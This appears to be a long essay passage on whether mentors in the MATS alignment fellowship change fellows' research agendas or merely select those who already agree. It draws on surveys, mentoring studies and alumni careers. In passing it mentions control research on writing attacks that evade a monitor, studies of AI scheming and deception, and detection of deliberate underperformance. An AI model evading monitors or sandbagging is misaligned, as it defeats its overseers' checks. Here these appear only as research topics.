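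These arguments don't all justify the same filter. The worry about capabilities research justifies asking whether an applicant cares about catastrophic risk, but not requiring agreement with an agenda, because the engineer who doubts reverse-engineering is as worried about deceptive AI as her mentor. The arguments about time and motivation favour requiring agreement, but mainly when the mentor has fixed the project in advance. Someone who rejects the premise of such a project would probably have a miserable three months, but could test that premise in a stream that lets fellows devise their own projects.

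Mentors who choose only people who agree with them lose useful critics. A fellow who knows the methods but thinks the agenda is wrong has a good reason to look for the experiment that would expose the mistake. Programmes have a similar problem when they filter applicants for a standard view of risk. Whichever ranking of risks they use as the standard, applicants who put a neglected risk near the top lose points, even if they turn out to be right.

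Stated beliefs are also easy to fake. Nanda gives enthusiasm little weight for this reason, and a list of AI risks must be even easier to fake, since an applicant can look up what safety researchers worry about. MATS's May analysis recommended keeping the risk-ranking question as a low-effort screen, and an internal memo cited there argues for filtering more aggressively. If the answer counts for more, more applicants will learn to give the expected one.

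MATS also hasn't shown that applicants who agree with their mentors become better fellows. When it published the analysis, mentors hadn't yet evaluated anyone in the 2026 cohort. For three earlier cohorts, MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* tried to predict mentors' ratings from the applications. The models explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation, with 55 to 67 fellows in each. The models for the two later cohorts included a reviewer's score for safety motivation. No feature was a strong predictor in all three cohorts.

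Even a strong correlation would have been hard to interpret, because mission alignment was one of the four qualities that made up a fellow's rating. In MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, a single factor accounts for 60–69% of the variation in mentors' ratings of domain skill, research execution, safety knowledge and mission alignment. The best researchers may be the most committed, but mentors may also assume that a fellow who does good work shares their goals, or rate a fellow's work more generously when the fellow agrees with them.

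On present evidence, mentors can reasonably ask whether applicants care about the risks, but they have little reason to require agreement with an agenda unless the project is already fixed. They could instead ask every applicant for the best objection to the stream's agenda and judge how good it is.

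## Whether mentors change newcomers' views or only pick those who agree

Mentors and fellows often agree on much before they start, but three months of full-time work could still change a fellow's mind. An engineer who hesitated between control and interpretability might join a control stream and still be working on control a year later. Her mentor may have convinced her. She may have trusted the mentor's judgement without examining it, or found it easier to carry on than to start again. Or she may have leaned towards control all along, in which case the mentor changed very little.

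### How mentoring could keep a fellow on an agenda

The project has the most immediate effect, because a mentor can use it to decide what a fellow thinks about for three months without trying to persuade her of anything. Suppose the mentor asks her to test whether a weak but trusted AI model can spot sabotage in code written by a stronger model. For twelve weeks she reads about sabotage and monitoring and hardly anything about the inside of neural networks. However, some fellows have more choice. In summer 2023, about a quarter of MATS fellows reported total control over their research direction, another quarter took an assigned project or picked one from a list, and the rest were somewhere in between.

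The work also gives her skills and code that suit one agenda better than others. She has learned to write attacks that evade a monitor, and she has built a test environment that she could reuse for a second control paper within weeks. Most of this would help her little in interpretability, where she would first have to learn to record and analyse a network's internal signals.

Meanwhile she picks up her mentor's view of the problem. A control mentor might reason that nobody can yet verify what a capable model is trying to do, so developers should prepare for the possibility that it is working against them. On this view, better monitoring is the obvious next step. An interpretability mentor could start from the same premise and conclude that researchers should learn to read models' goals directly. Both arguments are reasonable, but the engineer has spent three months with only one of them.

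Feedback teaches her what counts as a good result. If her mentor is delighted when a monitor withstands a determined attack but is indifferent to a neat finding about the model's internal representations, she will learn to look for results like the first. These standards may last longer than anything else she learns, because she will use them to choose later projects. But the amount of feedback must vary a lot. About half of the summer 2023 fellows had mentors who discussed only the broad outline of a project, while the others' mentors also discussed the details.

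Co-authors can keep a newcomer working on an agenda after the mentor has moved on, because one of them usually wants to write a follow-up paper. In a 2024 survey by MATS, 63% of the 72 alumni who responded had met a research collaborator through the programme.

Publication records could help to show whether the people or the subject kept her there. *Mentorship resources and citation-elite journal publication trajectories after training* (2026), a study of bioscientists, uses a separate measure for each:

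topic continuity = (mentoring-period topics that recur later) / (all mentoring-period topics)

co-author continuity = (co-authors on papers with the mentor who later write with the mentee again) / (all co-authors on those papers, apart from the mentor)

If four of the engineer's five topics recur but only one of her four co-authors does, she scores 0.8 on topics and 0.25 on co-authors. Her old collaborators probably aren't the main reason she stayed. But neither score measures what she believes, because someone can spend years on an agenda without thinking it the best one.

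### Persuasion, deference and the cost of switching

Persuasion means the engineer has examined the reasons for working on control and finds them good. Deference means she has adopted the mentor's conclusion because the mentor holds it, without checking the reasons. She might also have no strong opinion about control and continue working on it because that takes little effort.

A newcomer can seem convinced of her mentor's agenda when she has stayed with it only because switching is hard. Suppose her mentor works on control, and she thinks a year of her work would be worth 8 units there and 10 in interpretability, but retraining and losing contacts would take away 3 units if she switched. Switching would then be worth only 7 units, so she keeps working on control even though she considers interpretability the better agenda. In a survey of where alumni work, she would count as one of the mentor's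 successes.

These explanations lead to different predictions about what would make her leave. If the mentor abandoned control without saying why, a fellow who had merely deferred would lose her reason for believing in it, while one who had been weighing the arguments herself would want to hear the mentor's reasons and might well carry on. A grant for six months of retraining would probably persuade a fellow who had stayed to save effort to leave, but it would give a convinced one no reason to move.

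The difference also affects how much others should learn from fellows' opinions. Suppose 30 former fellows of one mentor all call control the most promising agenda. If they have each checked the argument, their agreement is some evidence that it is sound, although the mentor may have picked people who were likely to accept it. If they have all deferred to the mentor, a funder who counts 31 endorsements, the mentor's and the fellows', is counting one person's judgement 31 times. Newcomers who choose the agenda because so many researchers support it would then add to the count.

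Most fellows are probably persuaded on some points and defer to their mentor on others. A fellow can check every step of an argument for AI control and still take the mentor's word that the alternatives are hopeless. Persuasion can also be one-sided if a fellow hears the best case for one agenda every week and never hears a good case for another.

### Whether beginners should defer

MATS tells its fellows to "download but don't defer", meaning that they should learn their mentor's way of thinking without taking the mentor's conclusions on trust. Ryan Kidd (2023) offered this advice in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, in response to critics who feared that training programmes were filling the field with naive or overly deferential people.

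In the discussion below his post, Kidd described two ways training could fail. In the first, nobody absorbs the experts' models of the problem. Newcomers explore freely, but they are overconfident and repeat basic mistakes, and much of the field's knowledge goes to waste. A programme can prevent this by selecting people who learn well from mentors and encouraging them to do so. If it succeeds too well, it causes the second failure, in which everybody absorbs the experts' models and stops questioning them. Researchers then keep getting better at pursuing the field's existing ideas, but may not notice if those ideas are wrong. Kidd's remedy for this is to have fellows examine their assumptions and argue with their peers.

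A commenter thought MATS was too worried about deference. Beginners who don't learn from experienced researchers often learn from other beginners instead, so too little deference may be one cause of the naive views the critics disliked. The commenter argued that if the field is making any progress, there must be a growing number of experienced people to whom newcomers should defer, at least at first. On this view, the field needs mentors who are willing to teach and don't regard deference as a fault.

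This is a good argument for deferring to mentors about methods, but a much weaker one for deferring to them about agendas. A mentor who has watched many experiments fail can tell a newcomer which mistakes to avoid, and the newcomer can often find out within days whether the advice was sound. But no mentor has yet seen interpretability or control prevent a catastrophe, and experienced researchers disagree about which is more likely to. A newcomer who defers to one mentor therefore adopts the opinion of whoever they happened to be matched with, even though deferring to the experts as a group would leave them unsure.

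A beginner can therefore work on the mentor's project, in the mentor's way, for three months without concluding that the agenda is the best one available. This may be awkward, because a fellow who wants an extension needs the mentor's endorsement, which gives even a sceptical fellow a reason to sound convinced. Still, Kidd reports that several fellows switched mentors during the programme when their research interests diverged.

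Research on other sciences gives some support for learning from a mentor and then moving a moderate distance away. *The independence paradox in scientific careers* (2024) measures how far apart a mentor's and a mentee's topics are, using a network that links two papers when later work cites both. The mentees with the greatest long-term impact had neither stayed very close nor gone very far. The paper notes that the structure of citations may bias its measure of distance. Citations also reward work that colleagues already know how to appreciate, so they could be a poor guide in a field that may be mistaken about its central problem.

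MATS alumni's accounts of their mentors fit both sides of the argument. One respondent to the 2024 MATS survey got the most value from "internalizing the world-models of experienced alignment researchers", and gave as an example an understanding of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. That knowledge is mostly technical and a fellow can check it by running experiments, so acquiring it need not be deference, although the quoted phrase sounds like it. Another respondent mainly gained a better picture of the field, through "an osmosis process" that was hard to attribute to specific people.

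Other fellows may have as much influence as mentors. In the same survey, 82% of respondents called their peers the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, compared with 72% for mentorship. Only 46% of alumni answered, and those who benefited a lot from the programme may have been more likely to reply.

Even sincere accounts from fellows can't settle how much a mentor influenced them. One fellow from summer 2023 believed that they would have worked on far less promising problems without their mentor's research taste. The fellow may well be right, but by then the mentor had helped form the taste the fellow used to judge which problems were promising.

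### Why agreement afterwards proves little

Imagine that 50 fellows go through a stream over several years, and 46 of them end up favouring their mentor's agenda. This looks like strong influence until someone asks how many favoured it beforehand. If N is the number of fellows, B the number who agreed before they started and E the number who agree at the end, and if nobody who agreed at the start has changed their mind, then

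conversion rate = (E − B) / (N − B).

If 45 of the 50 fellows agreed with the mentor beforehand and 46 agreed afterward, the mentor convinced one of the other five, or 20%. If only 25 agreed beforehand and 46 agreed afterward, the mentor convinced 21 of the other 25, or 84%.

To measure how many fellows were converted, a programme would have to record each person's views before and after, because the totals don't show how many people moved in each direction. Suppose 45 fellows began in favour of the agenda but three of them stopped supporting it. There must then have been four converts rather than one, and the conversion rate is 80% instead of 20%.

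Even with individual records, fellows might have changed their minds for reasons unrelated to the mentor. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) calls this environmental confounding, which arises because people who know each other often share surroundings that affect them all. For example, a striking new result might make an agenda more attractive to everyone in the field. If 15 of 25 similar people who never met this mentor took up the agenda because of that result, then the mentor probably accounts for only about 6 of the 21 converts.

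The conversion rate can also understate a mentor's influence. Of the 45 fellows who agreed at the start, perhaps ten would have stopped favouring the agenda without the mentor's encouragement. In that case the stream has one convert but 11 people who favour the agenda because of the mentor. Newcomers' opinions are often tentative, so reinforcing existing agreement could easily matter more than conversion.

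*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) proves that observation alone can't separate selection from influence when an unrecorded trait affects both who pairs with whom and what they do later. For example, a taste for tidy mathematical explanations might lead a newcomer to choose an interpretability mentor and to stay in the field for years. The mentor's agenda would then predict the newcomer's later work even if the mentor had no influence on it. Adding more people to the data doesn't remove the problem, nor does assuming that all the relationships between variables are linear.

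Shalizi and Thomas show two ways around this problem. Researchers can record all the traits that determine whom people pair with, or all those that affect their later behaviour. In AI safety, the first looks like the more promising place to start, because MATS already holds applications, test scores and rankings from both mentors and applicants. But these records are incomplete, since interviewers may not write down their impressions of applicants, and applicants may have private reasons for preferring one stream to another.

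Studies of other sciences show that a resemblance between advisers and students is easily mistaken for the advisers' influence. *The Longevity of Innovation* (2026) finds that scientists who work across many fields tend to have had advisers who did the same, and infers that advisers pass on their research style. The resemblance is weaker among an adviser's later students, which the paper interprets as a decline in the adviser's influence. That may be right, but selection could produce the same pattern if young professors mainly attract students who share their unusual way of working, then attract a wider range of students once they become famous.

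Angrist and Diederichs (2025) checked for this kind of selection in advising at eight highly selective economics PhD programmes. Students of prolific, research-active advisers went on to publish more. If the advisers caused this, schools where they did more of the advising should also have produced more successful students overall. The evidence for that was much weaker, which suggests that prolific advisers attract many of the students who would have done well anyway. The study measured how much students published, not which ideas they adopted, but selection could also explain part of a mentor's apparent influence on ideas.

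### How a programme could separate selection from influence

Nobody appears to have published a study that separates selection from influence among alignment researchers. Several designs could do it, and most would cost little compared with running the programme.

The simplest method is to ask applicants what they think before they see the list of streams. Asking "how would you divide 100 researchers among these agendas?" is better than asking for a favourite, because it picks up small changes of mind. Someone who doesn't select or evaluate fellows would have to collect the answers and keep them from the mentors, or applicants would write what they thought mentors wanted to read. The programme could ask fellows the same question at the end and again a year later, along with what they would work on if they could switch agendas without retraining. The second question would help distinguish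 fellows who believe in an agenda from those who stay with it only because switching is hard. Rejected applicants should get the same questions, to show how opinion was changing in the wider field.

A programme could also compare fellows who joined their first-choice stream with fellows who joined one lower on their list. The summer 2026 cohort at MATS included many of both. Suppose two applicants both prefer interpretability to control, but one joins a control stream because the interpretability places run out. If both are doing interpretability two years later, the control mentor has had little lasting effect. If each has stayed where the programme put them, the placement mattered, though perhaps only by giving them different skills and contacts. The comparison is imperfect because the interpretability mentor presumably preferred one applicant for a reason, and that applicant may have been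 more committed to the subject.

Comparing applicants who narrowly won a place with those who narrowly missed one reduces this problem. When a mentor has four places, the fourth- and fifth-ranked applicants are probably much alike, but only the fourth gets in. A single stream provides almost no evidence, so a programme would have to pool many. If about half of the applicants later worked on the agenda, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be around 28 percentage points with 25 people in each group and about 9 with 250. A programme with 25 streams would need ten cohorts to reach 250, taking one pair from each stream per cohort. Applicants who narrowly miss a place may also find a similar mentor elsewhere, which would make mentors' influence look smaller than it is.

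Mentors who withdraw after the matching provide another comparison. If a mentor falls ill, for example, that mentor's fellows have gone through the same selection as everyone else but receive little or no mentoring. If they stay with the agenda as often as fellows whose mentors remained, selection is the more likely explanation. The reason for withdrawing has to be unrelated to the agenda, because a mentor who quits when the research stops working gives fellows a reason to leave as well.

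Si and Wang (2026) compare scientists' output before and after the unexpected death of an eminent collaborator in the life sciences. High-quality output fell significantly only among collaborators who had been intellectually close to the person who died. This suggests that close colleagues had been giving each other ideas and weren't merely similar people. But the collaborators were already working scientists, and the study measured their output rather than their beliefs.

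A comparison like Angrist and Diederichs's could use whole cohorts. MATS roughly halved interpretability's share between winter 2023-24 and the following winter. If mentors largely determine what fellows do afterwards, alumni of the later cohort should be much less likely to work on interpretability today than alumni of the earlier one. The gap should be small if fellows mostly follow their earlier interests. Researchers' interests across the field also changed over that year, so the comparison would again need rejected applicants from both years as a baseline.

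### What happens when chance picks the mentor

Randomly assigning mentors would remove most of these doubts, and researchers have done this in other settings. Eesley and Wang (2017), in *Social influence in career choice*, studied a Stanford entrepreneurship class in which student teams worked on ideas for new businesses. According to Stanford Engineering, about 61% of the teams over four years were randomly assigned mentors who had started their own companies.

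Eesley and Wang found that students mentored by an entrepreneur were more likely to go into entrepreneurial careers. The effect was largest among students whose parents weren't entrepreneurs, presumably because the others already had an example at home. The mentors made students more likely to join a young company, but not to found one.

This is the clearest evidence here that a mentor can change what someone does next, because the students and mentors didn't choose each other. By analogy, alignment mentors might have the most effect on newcomers who have never met anyone in the field, and might find it easier to move people into existing projects than to inspire new agendas. The analogy is loose, because everyone in the class had already shown an interest in entrepreneurship, and joining a start-up doesn't require accepting a disputed theory about where AI is heading.

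Random matching also needn't be disruptive. Karas (2026), in *The Effect of Student–Advisor Match on Retention and Performance*, studied a small Dutch college that assigns academic advisers to students at random. Students benefited from having an adviser from their own department, but not from having one of the same origin or gender. An adviser who helps choose courses plays a much smaller part in a student's life than a MATS mentor does in a newcomer's, so a college can tolerate some poor matches.

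A research programme could use lotteries where the options are closely matched. If a fellow likes two streams equally and both mentors would be happy to have them, the programme could flip a coin, with almost no downside for anyone. Mentors could also mark a few applicants as equally good and let the programme draw lots for the last place. The programme probably couldn't assign all its fellows by lottery, because it would be foolish to send a philosopher with no coding experience to a stream that needs an engineer.

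In *Should Human Capital Development Programs be Mandatory or Voluntary?*, Sandvik, Saouma and colleagues designed a trial to separate selection from influence among newly hired sales agents at a US call centre. In one branch, they assigned mentors at random. In the other, they first asked agents whether they wanted a mentor, then randomly chose which volunteers got one. Comparing volunteers with and without a mentor isolates the effect of mentoring, while comparing unmentored volunteers with agents who declined shows how volunteers already differed. An oversubscribed fellowship could copy the volunteer branch, since every applicant has already asked for a mentor.

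### What advisers pass on without being chosen for it

When nobody will assign mentors at random, researchers can look at traits that neither side considered when pairing up. Liu, Stuart and Azoulay (2017) apply this idea to biomedical scientists in *Social Influence Given (Partially) Deliberate Matching*. People choose each other for a few qualities that matter to the relationship, but their partners also have many other attitudes. A young biologist might pick a laboratory for its work on a certain protein and learn only later that the professor often patents discoveries. If the biologist then starts patenting too, selection is a less likely explanation for that than for their shared interest in the protein.

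The young scientists did tend to adopt their advisers' attitude to commercial science, judging by their patents. Liu and colleagues used several methods to check whether selection explained this. One method estimates how likely each scientist was to have a patenting adviser, and gives more weight to scientists for whom the type of adviser they actually had was unlikely. This makes the scientists with and without patenting advisers more alike in everything the researchers recorded. Unrecorded differences remain, so the study also used an instrumental variable, which affects who gets which adviser but has no other effect on whether a scientist patents. Qualitative evidence also supported a causal interpretation.

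*Academic Entrepreneurship*, a later study of PhD students at an elite American university, finds that students of professors with businesses on the side published less and were less likely to become professors themselves. It attributes this mainly to how the professors trained their students, not to which students they attracted. It considers a change in the students' research orientation a less plausible explanation, so a mentor can apparently affect a student's career without changing what the student wants to study.

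The approach of Liu and colleagues doesn't carry over to the main question about alignment mentors, because applicants choose MATS streams largely for their agendas and mentors look for people who suit those agendas. Weighting could correct for the parts of the match that MATS records, but a good instrumental variable would be hard to find. Visa rules, for example, might push some fellows towards mentors in London instead of Berkeley, but they would also affect which employers could hire those fellows later, and so what they worked on.

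Surveying fellows before and after the programme could help separate influence from selection on opinions that play little part in matching them with mentors. Two interpretability mentors might want the same skills and offer similar projects, yet disagree about whether safety researchers should work at frontier AI companies, or about how soon AI will be able to do their jobs. If their fellows began with similar views on these questions and ended up divided along the same lines as the mentors, the mentors probably influenced them. Many mentors publish their opinions, so the programme would also have to ask whether fellows knew those opinions before applying. Most streams have only a few fellows, so it would need results from several cohorts to draw a meaningful conclusion.

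## Whether newcomers stay on their mentor's agenda

Persistence here means that a fellow still works on their mentor's agenda years later. A mentor who persuades a fellow to work on an agenda for three months has shaped one project, but the effect on the field is much larger if the fellow persists.

A former fellow can stay close to a mentor's work in several ways. Take the engineer who spent her fellowship testing whether a weak, trusted model can spot sabotage in a stronger model's code. Two years later she might have kept any of the following:

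- The problem: she is still trying to catch AI systems that sabotage code.
- The method: she still has one model monitor another, but now she is looking for bad medical advice.
- The threat model, meaning her account of how AI could cause a catastrophe: she still worries most about models that work against their developers, but she now drafts regulation.
- The collaborators: she still writes papers with her mentor or her mentor's colleagues, whatever the subject.

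Fully staying on an agenda means keeping its problem, its methods and its reason for mattering, which is mainly its threat model. Collaborators aren't part of an agenda, and a fellow can follow them to another one.

### Marius Hobbhahn and Apollo Research

Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive AI. He took part in MATS under Evan Hubinger in winter 2022-23 and has kept Hubinger's threat model since, but his methods have changed more than once.

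Hobbhahn already held that threat model when he arrived. In his September 2022 post, *Why deceptive alignment matters for AGI safety*, he argued that most AI disasters look worse if the system is only pretending to share its developers' goals. Hubinger commented on a draft, and Hobbhahn adopted Hubinger's terms. Their agreement predates the mentoring, although Hubinger's writing may have helped produce it.

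The project he did at MATS looks quite different. For *More findings on memorization and double descent*, he trained tiny neural networks to see when they memorise individual examples and when they learn general features. Their errors on new data peaked at the transition between the two. He could read the memorised entries from the weights of the simplest networks, but he found no way to do this in slightly more complicated ones. He suspected such work might help people detect backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers.

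On his website, Hobbhahn describes his time at MATS as "Research on deceptive alignment", but someone classifying him by his papers would probably have put him under interpretability. Both labels are fair, because deceptive alignment motivated his work and interpretability was the method he used.

Apollo Research launched in May 2023 with eight people and two lines of work, interpretability and behavioural evaluations (tests of what a model does). Its founders thought interpretability wasn't yet ready for use on the most advanced models. Its *18-month update* (2024) still lists both lines, but its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes teams for scheming research, monitoring and governance, with no separate interpretability team. Evaluations had also become the second priority in scheming research, because tests of today's models can't show what the next generation will do. Hobbhahn still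 worries about the same danger as in 2022, and he testified about it to the US Senate in 2026.

Hobbhahn says that Apollo almost certainly wouldn't exist without MATS, because the programme let many of Apollo's founders get to know one another's work before they committed to anything. His lasting collaborators seem to have been his peers more than his mentor, Hubinger, who wasn't one of the founders.

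He dropped the question he had studied at MATS, how networks memorise, but founding Apollo brought him closer to Hubinger's subject, deceptive AI. Anyone measuring persistence therefore has to specify whether they are comparing a fellow's later work with the fellowship project or with the mentor's wider agenda.

Judging whether a newcomer stayed on a mentor's agenda may also require considering more than one mentor. Beth Barnes had supervised Hobbhahn at AI Safety Camp, and by 2022 she was working on how to tell when AI is close to being dangerous. That work is closer to Apollo's evaluations than Hobbhahn's memorisation project was.

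### Other alumni who stayed or left

Thomas Larsen moved much further from his mentors' work. At MATS he worked under John Wentworth and then Nate Soares, both known for agent foundations. According to MATS, he continued that work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, then left to found the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy organisation. He is now at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI will develop. Whether he counts as having stayed on his mentors' agenda therefore depends on how long after the programme one checks.

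Larsen's mentors may still have influenced him a great deal. He says that before MATS he was studying an abstract mathematical theory because he liked mathematics, and had no view of his own about which parts of alignment mattered. He credits the programme with giving him a much deeper view of the problem. He could have kept that view while concluding that policy was a better way to act on it.

Johannes Treutlein kept his connection with Hubinger but changed topics. Their joint paper was about the risks of AI models that make predictions, and he followed it with one on how to reward such models for predicting honestly. He now looks for weaknesses in safety techniques at Anthropic, where Hubinger also works. His work would show more continuity if measured by his collaborators than by the topics of his papers.

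Joseph Bloom, a former fellow of Neel Nanda's, has kept more closely to interpretability. He leads the model transparency team at the UK AI Security Institute, which has published work on detecting models that deliberately underperform in tests. Nanda's own team has meanwhile turned to work that it can check against concrete safety tasks, as *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) explains. A fellow who kept to what Nanda taught in 2023 could therefore be further from his current agenda than one who moved towards practical problems.

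MATS features all four men on its website, so their careers are probably more successful than most. Their careers show that a newcomer can persist in one way without persisting in another, but not how often this happens.

### What the alumni surveys recorded

The 2024 MATS alumni survey covered the first four programmes, from winter 2021-22 to summer 2023. It had 72 respondents, a response rate of 46%, which implies about 157 alumni in all. MATS reported these results:

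| Outcome | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Working in alignment | 78% |
| – employed or interning | 49% |
| – independent research | 29% |
| Working on AI capabilities | 1.4% |
| Had published alignment research during or since MATS | 68% |
| Had got past a first job interview since MATS | 54% |
| Met a research collaborator through MATS | 63% |
| Met a mentor or adviser through MATS | 54% |
| Made none of the listed kinds of connection | 15% |

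Of those who got past a first interview and gave details, 64% accepted a job. MATS also asked about publications, and 78% said theirs would possibly or probably not have happened without the programme.

The low response rate leaves a lot of room for error. If none of the alumni who didn't reply were working in alignment, the true share would be 36%, and if all of them were, it would be 90%. Neither extreme is likely, but people who had left the field had less reason to answer.

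The survey recorded whether people stayed in the field, not whether they stayed on their mentor's agenda. Anyone who left alignment had almost certainly left the agenda too, so at most about 78% of respondents could have stayed on it, and the true share could be far lower. The 63% who met a collaborator may no longer have been working with that person, and those who were may have changed subject.

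Some of the written answers concern whether alumni stayed on their mentor's agenda. One alumnus was trying to turn an idea from MATS into a PhD project. Another had been in "continuous productive research dialogue" with their mentor for almost two years, and a third was thinking of moving into governance. MATS could sort such answers by agenda, but it has published only a selection of them.

More recent figures also don't show whether alumni stayed on their mentor's agenda. At the start of 2026, MATS reported that about 80% of its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security, and it later gave 75% on its website. Larsen and Treutlein both count toward such a figure, though only one of them still works with his mentor's colleagues.

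MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, its published analysis of the survey, covers employers, publications and funding, but not research topics. The sample leans heavily towards engaged and successful alumni, according to the analysis. The employer categories also look unreliable, because all 18 respondents from the newest cohort are counted as working at a frontier lab, while 94% are also counted as working at an AI safety organisation. Nobody appears to have published data on how many alumni of an alignment programme kept their research topics.

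### Persistence in older sciences

The closest comparable data come from chemistry, neuroscience and physics. *The independence paradox in scientific careers* covers about 500,000 mentor–mentee pairs and 80,000 scientists with at least 20 papers each, from 1960 to 2021. It combines a crowd-sourced record of who mentored whom with a database of their publications.

An algorithm sorts each pair's network of jointly cited papers into clusters, and a cluster of at least ten papers counts as a topic. A topic is primary for the mentor if its share of the mentor's papers is above the median share for the mentor's topics, and secondary otherwise. For example, if a mentor's four topics have 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of the papers, the median is 22.5%, so the first two are primary and the last two secondary.

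The study measures the distance between mentor and mentee as

L = (1 / (|E| × |R|)) × Σ d(e, r),

where E is the set of the mentee's papers, R is the set of the mentor's, and d(e, r) is the number of links on the shortest path between one paper from each set. The sum runs over all such pairs, so L is the average number of steps from the mentee's work to the mentor's. As a check, the study also had a language model compare the papers' titles and abstracts, which doesn't depend on who cited whom.

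By both measures, long-term impact peaked at an intermediate distance from the mentor. The most-cited fifth of mentees usually combined some of their mentor's topics with new ones. Mentees who later surpassed their mentors tended to start in the mentors' secondary topics and then branch out into new ones. Those who kept writing papers with their mentor after the first five years tended to have lower impact in chemistry and neuroscience, but those who shared other collaborators with their mentor tended to have higher impact in all three fields.

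This suggests that a mentor's side interests may be a good place for a newcomer to start. It doesn't show that moving away from a mentor causes success, because able scientists may find independence easier. The regressions also include only people with careers of at least 30 years, so they omit anyone who tried to become independent early and had to leave science.

The best amount of persistence with a topic may also change over a career. *Mentorship resources and citation-elite journal publication trajectories after training*, a bioscience study, found that researchers who kept their topics in the first three years after training tended to publish more papers in highly cited journals later. The association became less favourable over longer periods, perhaps because successful researchers broaden their interests.

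Newcomers can keep working with a mentor's collaborators after the mentor is no longer directly involved. Hong, Liu and Ni (2026), in *Advisor career stage and PhD advisee outcomes*, studied 250,838 American adviser–student pairs. They counted a tie as inherited if the graduate later worked with one of the adviser's co-authors without the adviser. In mathematics and computing, students of late-career advisers had 24% higher odds of inheriting a tie than students of early-career ones. In medicine and health, the pattern was reversed. Alignment is a young field, so many of its mentors probably have fewer contacts to pass on than a senior professor does.

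Newcomers may be less likely to stay on their mentor's agenda in alignment. A PhD student spends years on a mentor's subject and often leaves with several papers on it, while a fellow has three months, or a little over a year with an extension, and may leave with one. Alignment topics also change quickly, as Apollo's and Nanda's changes of method show. But alignment has few agendas and few employers, so a former fellow might stay near a mentor's work for lack of alternatives.

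### Measuring persistence from public papers

Anyone could estimate persistence among alignment fellows from public records, without the programmes' help. Checking 12 and 36 months after a fellowship would catch both quick departures and slow ones like Larsen's. The months should be counted from the end of the fellowship, including any extension, because otherwise many fellows would only just have stopped working under their mentors at the 12-month check.

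The 12-month check could use papers that appear 6 to 18 months after the fellowship, and the 36-month check those that appear 30 to 42 months after it. The count would have to exclude late papers from the fellowship itself, which often name the programme in their acknowledgements. The bioscience study had a similar problem and counted papers published up to three years after graduation as part of the training. Forum posts should also count, because LessWrong posts were the most common kind of publication in the 2024 survey.

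The next step is to describe the mentor's agenda using the mentor's own papers from the two years before the cohort. Also comparing the fellow's work with the mentor's latest papers would show whether the two had shifted in the same direction. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) provides usable labels, since its entries give each agenda's general approach and its theory of how the work would help. Two readers who didn't know who had mentored whom could then label each paper's problem, method and threat model. The author lists would show who had kept the same collaborators.

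Software that compares abstracts, as in the independence study, would be quicker and could handle thousands of papers. It would probably work well for problems and methods but badly for threat models, which many abstracts omit. For example, Hobbhahn's memorisation posts would look unrelated to deceptive AI.

Raw persistence would still be misleading, because the whole field's interests move. Interpretability made up 44% of fellows' research at MATS in winter 2023-24, so even a fellow who later picked a project at random from that mix would have had a 44% chance of matching an interpretability mentor. A better measure is

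excess persistence = (share of a stream's former fellows on its agenda) − (share of other fellows from the same cohort on that agenda),

with both shares taken at the same date. Suppose that after 36 months 60% of a control stream's former fellows work on control, but so do 50% of fellows from other streams. The excess is 10 points. If only 30% of an interpretability stream's former fellows still work on interpretability, but just 15% of the others do, the excess is 15 points. The control stream kept more of its people, but its agenda had become popular with everyone. Excess persistence still wouldn't separate influence from selection.

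The baseline rate of agreement across the field matters most for threat models. In his 2022 post, Hobbhahn guessed that many or most people in alignment already believed deception was central to the worst risks. If four-fifths of the field shares a threat model, a fellow who still holds it after three years may have learned it from someone other than their mentor.

Fellows who publish nothing are harder to classify. Suppose a stream has 40 former fellows, of whom 24 publish something in the period and 12 of those are still on the agenda. Persistence is 50% among those who published, but it could be anywhere from 30% to 70% among all 40, depending on how many of the other 16 are still on the agenda. Some of the 16 may be continuing the same research inside companies that don't publish it, so it would be a mistake to count them all as leavers. Job titles and staff pages could narrow the range,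 although they are more likely to show someone's employer than their research question.

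## Research lineages that descend from the founding groups

A research lineage is a chain in which each researcher mentors the next and passes on problems, methods or assumptions. An agenda can outlast the people who started it if fellows who stay on it later teach it to newcomers. Alignment is a young field, but its founding groups have already trained people who now train others.

### What counts as a lineage

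A mentoring link counts here if one researcher supervised another's work for a set period, as a MATS mentor, doctoral adviser or team leader does. A problem, method or assumption from that supervision must also still show in the junior researcher's later work. Co-authorship or a shared employer alone doesn't qualify. A lineage has at least two links, because a former mentee must in turn pass something on to someone else.

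These conditions establish descent, which is a weaker claim than influence. Marius Hobbhahn, for example, already shared Evan Hubinger's worry about deceptive AI when Hubinger became his mentor, so their link counts as descent but is poor evidence that Hubinger changed Hobbhahn's mind.

An organisation can contain several lineages. Anthropic employs both Hubinger, who came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Chris Olah, who founded a quite different line of research on how neural networks work internally. A school of thought is an even looser grouping, since it includes anyone who agrees with its ideas, even people who have only read them on a blog.

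The philosopher Imre Lakatos defined a research programme as a series of theories with a hard core of assumptions that researchers refuse to give up, surrounded by a protective belt of assumptions that they adjust when predictions fail. For example, when Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's laws, which were the core, and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. They then found Neptune. Lakatos called a programme progressive when such adjustments predict new facts and degenerating when they only explain failures away.

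A research programme is a set of claims and a lineage is a line of mentors and mentees, so either can continue after the other ends. A mentee who revises the programme's auxiliary hypotheses is still developing it, while one who abandons its core claims has left the programme but remains in the mentor's lineage.

### MIRI and agent foundations

MIRI, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, is the oldest of the founding groups. Its core assumption was that nobody could safely build a superintelligent AI without understanding intelligence far better than anyone does now. The group could hold that assumption while revising the particular mathematical problems it worked on, such as how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself.

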